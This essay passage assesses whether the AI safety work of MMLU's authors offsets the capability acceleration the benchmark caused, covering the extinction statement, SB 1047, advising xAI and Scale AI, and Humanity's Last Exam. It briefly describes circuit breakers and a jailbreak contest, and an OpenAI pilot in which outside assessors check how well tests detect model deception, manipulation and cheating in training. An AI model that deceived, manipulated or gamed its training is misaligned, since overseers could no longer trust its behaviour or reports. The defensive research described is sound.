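The best-known result of Hendrycks's influence is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on May 30, 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody in Meta's leadership signed. Dawn Song, one of MMLU's authors, did, but the Center presented her as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy, a reputation that owes little to MMLU.

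Hendrycks attributed the result to the order in which he asked people. He had a sense of who would sign alone, who would want to see two or three friends on the list and who would want seven, and he approached them in that order over about a month. He thought a single email to everybody would have failed completely. Suppose one person will sign alone, a second will sign if one other person has, a third if two have, and so on. If Hendrycks asks them in that order, everyone signs. If they all have to answer on the same day, only the first signs. He needed to know who trusted whom. People may have read his messages because of his reputation, but MMLU plays no part in his account of the result.

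CNN (2023) reported that David Krueger, an AI professor at Cambridge, first proposed the Center's statement. Krueger had commented on a draft of the MMLU paper in 2020, so he and Hendrycks knew each other before the test was famous. Without Hendrycks, somebody else might have organised a similar warning, since the Future of Life Institute had already published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The leading companies' chief executives had not signed that letter, though, and their signatures made the Center's statement unusual.

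It is harder to say whether the statement lowered the risk. IT Brew (2023) noted that many signatories were corporate leaders developing the technology they were warning about. None of them promised to do anything differently, and a warning of extinction can also be good publicity for a powerful product. Critics also worried that the statement would distract people from present harms such as biased algorithms. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and compared the signatories to atomic scientists who warned about their own inventions.

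The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the companies carried on as before. The statement's value probably lies in how it helped other people. An official who wanted to work on catastrophic risk could now raise the subject much more easily by pointing to the heads of three leading AI companies. That seems a real benefit, but MMLU probably deserves only a small part of the credit.

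### SB 1047

The Center's most ambitious attempt to change the law was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes and undergo outside audits. Hendrycks played a big role in drafting it, according to Goldman (2024) in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*.

The bill would probably have existed in some form without him. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, traces it to State Senator Scott Wiener's conversations at San Francisco gatherings about the future of AI. The Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill with a youth organisation and a progressive non-profit that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster. The lobbying arm's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that Wiener had announced that he wanted a bill before asking the co-sponsors for help,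 and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Neither account mentions MMLU. A senator looking for technical advice would naturally turn to an organisation that had just gathered signatures from Hinton, Bengio and three chief executives, so the statement they signed is a more likely reason for his interest than the test.

The bill passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the State Senate by 29 to 9. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

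SB 1047 therefore reduced risk only indirectly, if at all. Wiener returned with SB 53, a milder bill that became law in 2025. In a statement published by the California State Senate, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman welcomed it because it would provide information about AI's risks. The fight over SB 1047 may have made SB 53 possible by showing which demands the governor and the industry would not accept. It also gave opponents of regulation a victory and taught them to organise. The benefit of SB 53 seems likely to outweigh that harm, but only part of the benefit is due to the Center, and only part of the Center's share is due to MMLU.

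The campaign also damaged Hendrycks's standing in some circles. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for making AI models secure. Pirate Wires argued in July 2024 that he stood to profit from the compliance market his own bill would create. Hendrycks answered that the audits would resemble an accountant's check that a company had done what it promised, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires was unconvinced, because auditors might still need data from tools like Gray Swan's. On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on the bill and would never be a compliance auditor, and that Hendrycks would give up his whole financial stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten puts the stake at about $20 million. Giving up that much is strong evidence that money was not his motive, though a founder who plans to write laws would do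 better to avoid such a stake from the start.

### Advising xAI and Scale AI

Hendrycks has also tried to influence AI companies directly. In 2023 the Center's newsletter, which he edits, warned that a new AI company from Elon Musk would probably intensify competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed a senior employee at the company, xAI, to ask how it planned to approach safety, and the conversation led to him becoming its safety adviser.

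Hendrycks told TIME that his graduate research on safety had helped him get the position at xAI. This is the nearest thing to testimony about MMLU's role, but it is ambiguous. He classes everything he has done since GELU as safety research, so he may have been including MMLU, but an interviewer at xAI could just as well have been impressed by his papers on robustness. Musk knew the test, since Hendrycks has quoted him describing it as roughly an undergraduate exam.

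Hendrycks's decision to join xAI after warning about its effects looks inconsistent. He replied that the warning still stood and that competitive pressure was the largest risk factor. He said Musk's resources would make xAI a leading developer anyway, so he would rather help make its systems safe. He takes a salary of $1 a year and has no equity. His defence holds only if xAI would be just as strong without him. That is plausible for a part-time adviser, though a respected safety researcher also lends a new company credibility.

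There is little public evidence of what Hendrycks's advice to xAI changed. He said in 2024 that he was exploring a rule that AI systems should exercise "reasonable care", meaning they should not foreseeably cause the sort of harm that leads to a court case. His clearest success may have been Musk's and xAI's support for SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Astral Codex Ten's author guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. However, Musk had worried about AI for years, and his endorsement did not prevent the bill's veto.

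In November 2024 Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models. He said he had been working with the company on research for a year, had no equity and would earn $12 a year. Goldman noted that Scale would gain an adviser with connections throughout the industry, and possibly closer ties to the incoming Trump administration through Musk.

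Hendrycks takes only token salaries, so there is little reason to suspect that he can be bought, but a researcher can depend on a company in other ways. An adviser who criticises a company too sharply may lose access, and a non-profit that relies on a company to fund a project has a reason to stay on good terms with it. There is no known example of Hendrycks withholding criticism for such reasons. The risk still lowers the expected value of his influence, because regulators and journalists can't be sure how freely he can speak about two of the companies he knows best.

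### Zou, Steinhardt and Burns

Some of the co-authors' work is easier to defend because it produced methods that anyone can examine. Andy Zou, another co-founder of Gray Swan, worked with Hendrycks and others on circuit breakers, a technique for stopping models from helping with dangerous requests. Circuit breakers act on a model's internal activity, whereas most safety training rewards or punishes what the model writes. The researchers find the internal patterns that accompany harmful output, then train the model to shift those patterns in a random direction whenever they appear. The model's output then becomes incoherent, so it can't finish a harmful answer even if a user has tricked it into starting one.

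Hendrycks estimated in September 2024 that circuit breakers might raise reliability from 90% to 99%, a tenfold cut in failures. In a competition then under way, several hundred people tried to break 25 models. After about three days and perhaps 20,000 attempts, only the three models with circuit breakers remained unbroken. Hendrycks warned that they might be broken the next day, and the contest covered only single messages, not long conversations. Even so, circuit breakers directly address a safety problem that more computation alone does not solve. MMLU probably contributed little to this work beyond introducing Zou to the research group, which another joint paper could have done.

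Steinhardt's influence is now the most visible. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce, which he leads, as one of four "embedded assessors", along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December and examine how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat in training. They can read models' unedited reasoning and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and equipment.

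The pilot has considerable limits. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal models. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that safety researchers complained the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was happier with the choice of assessors but agreed that they lacked the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

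It is too early to know whether any of this will make OpenAI's models safer, and it is hard to trace any of it to a test from 2020. Steinhardt's work on a famous benchmark made him an obvious person to judge other people's tests, so MMLU may well have helped Transluce gain trust. But he was already a Berkeley professor with a Stanford doctorate, and he had done research at OpenAI and co-written a well-known paper on safety.

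Collin Burns nearly gained more direct power than any of his MMLU co-authors. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for AI safety, then picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was preparing to start. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, identified him by his former jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. On his own website, Burns lists MMLU below two papers on alignment. One presents a way to find what a model internally treats as true without giving it the right answers. The other studies whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a stronger model, which people will need to do if AI becomes more capable than they are. These papers are more relevant to a safety post than MMLU is. Because Burns never took up the post, his selection does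 not help offset any acceleration MMLU caused.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The later achievement that owes most to MMLU is another benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). Hendrycks has said that a conversation with Musk, who thought existing tests such as MMLU were too easy, inspired him to create it. His fame as a maker of tests thus led fairly directly to the new project. The team came mostly from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with Hendrycks and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, among the senior authors. It also included Mantas Mazeika, who had co-written the MMLU paper.

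They collected questions from specialists around the world and offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Human experts reviewed, in two rounds, only the questions that the leading AI models had failed to answer correctly. The public version has 2,500 questions, about two fifths of them in mathematics. Hendrycks wanted the best models to score between zero and 10% at first, and hoped it would be the last test of academic knowledge anyone would need.

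Developers soon treated Humanity's Last Exam as a target. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it claimed the top score on the exam, using a test led by its own safety adviser to show that it was ahead. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported the claim in a story about an accelerating race. By autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions.

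This is a problem for the offset argument, because some of the standing that was supposed to make up for a general capability test was used to make another one. Hendrycks's objection to hill climbing on tests of dangerous skills doesn't apply to a general exam. In the invented example, two more days of acceleration at 0.001 points each would cancel all 0.002 points that the standing was worth.

Scale's involvement is a concrete example of the independence problem. The New York Times' *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025) noted that Hendrycks advised Scale, which built the exam with him. Scale sells help with training data, so some of its customers may be competing on a test it helped write. Hendrycks kept some questions private to deter companies from inflating their scores by cheating. This is an improvement on MMLU, whose answers anyone could download, but it doesn't remove Scale's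 conflict of interest, because Scale helped collect the private questions too.

The exam may also have helped safety, because outsiders needed a harder test than MMLU to see how fast AI was improving. Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* used it to warn against expecting AI's remaining weaknesses to be permanent, and pointed to agents that were already learning to work without close supervision. By 2025 developers had many other hard tests to aim at, so the exam probably sped them up less than MMLU could have in 2021, but those other tests also made it less informative. A review by the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested that around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

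How much to subtract is a matter of judgment. Even a critic who thinks Humanity's Last Exam did more harm than good should attribute to MMLU only the part of that harm that depended on its authors' fame. Their fame probably mattered more for Humanity's Last Exam than for the Statement on AI Risk or SB 1047, because having written famous tests is a much better reason to trust someone with a new test than with a bill.

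### Whether an offset can justify the test

Even if the authors' safety work outweighed the harm from acceleration, that would not necessarily justify publishing MMLU. It depends partly on whether the work resulted from MMLU. If Hendrycks could organise the statement on AI risk only because MMLU had made him famous, the statement counts towards MMLU's net effect. If he would have organised it anyway, it is at most compensation, like paying to remove carbon dioxide after a flight. Compensation bears on whether the authors have done more good than harm in their careers, but it doesn't change MMLU's own effect.

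Offsetting is more appealing for AI risk than for many other harms. Someone who injures one stranger and rescues another has still wronged the first, but a global catastrophe threatens everybody, so the people endangered by a small rise in its probability are also protected by a larger fall. However, the effects are harder to measure than carbon emissions. A traveller can look up the emissions from a flight and pay to offset them in advance, but nobody knows by how many days MMLU sped up AI development or how much risk the Statement on AI Risk removed. Nor had anybody promised in 2020 to offset any acceleration.

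What the authors could foresee in 2020 also matters. Hendrycks thought about credibility early in his career, and said he wrote the GELU paper before turning to safety to show that he could "learn the ropes". There is no sign that he planned MMLU in the same way, and he could not have foreseen the Center, the bill or the job at xAI. But he might have foreseen that the test would probably both speed up AI and make its authors influential if it became famous, and would do neither if it stayed obscure. An author who meant to use any fame for safety could reasonably have expected that influence to offset some of the acceleration, provided it was likely to work. The veto of SB 1047 and the reversal over Burns's appointment show how easily such influence can fail.

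If this argument justified MMLU, it would also justify almost any advance in capabilities by someone with good intentions and a plan to become important. The head of an AI company can say that building the most powerful models is the way to gain influence over how the world handles them. A stricter version of the argument would depend on whether the same influence was available with less acceleration. For Hendrycks it may have been, since his 2019 robustness benchmark brought him many citations without giving developers of language models a target. But an image benchmark might not have interested the people who run language-model companies.

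Later safety work can improve the net outcome of publishing MMLU without making the decision to publish it any wiser. The best defence of that decision is that people in 2020 needed to know what language models could do and had no good way to find out. That defence would be just as strong if Hendrycks had left AI research in 2021 and never worked on safety again, even though MMLU's net effect might then have been worse.
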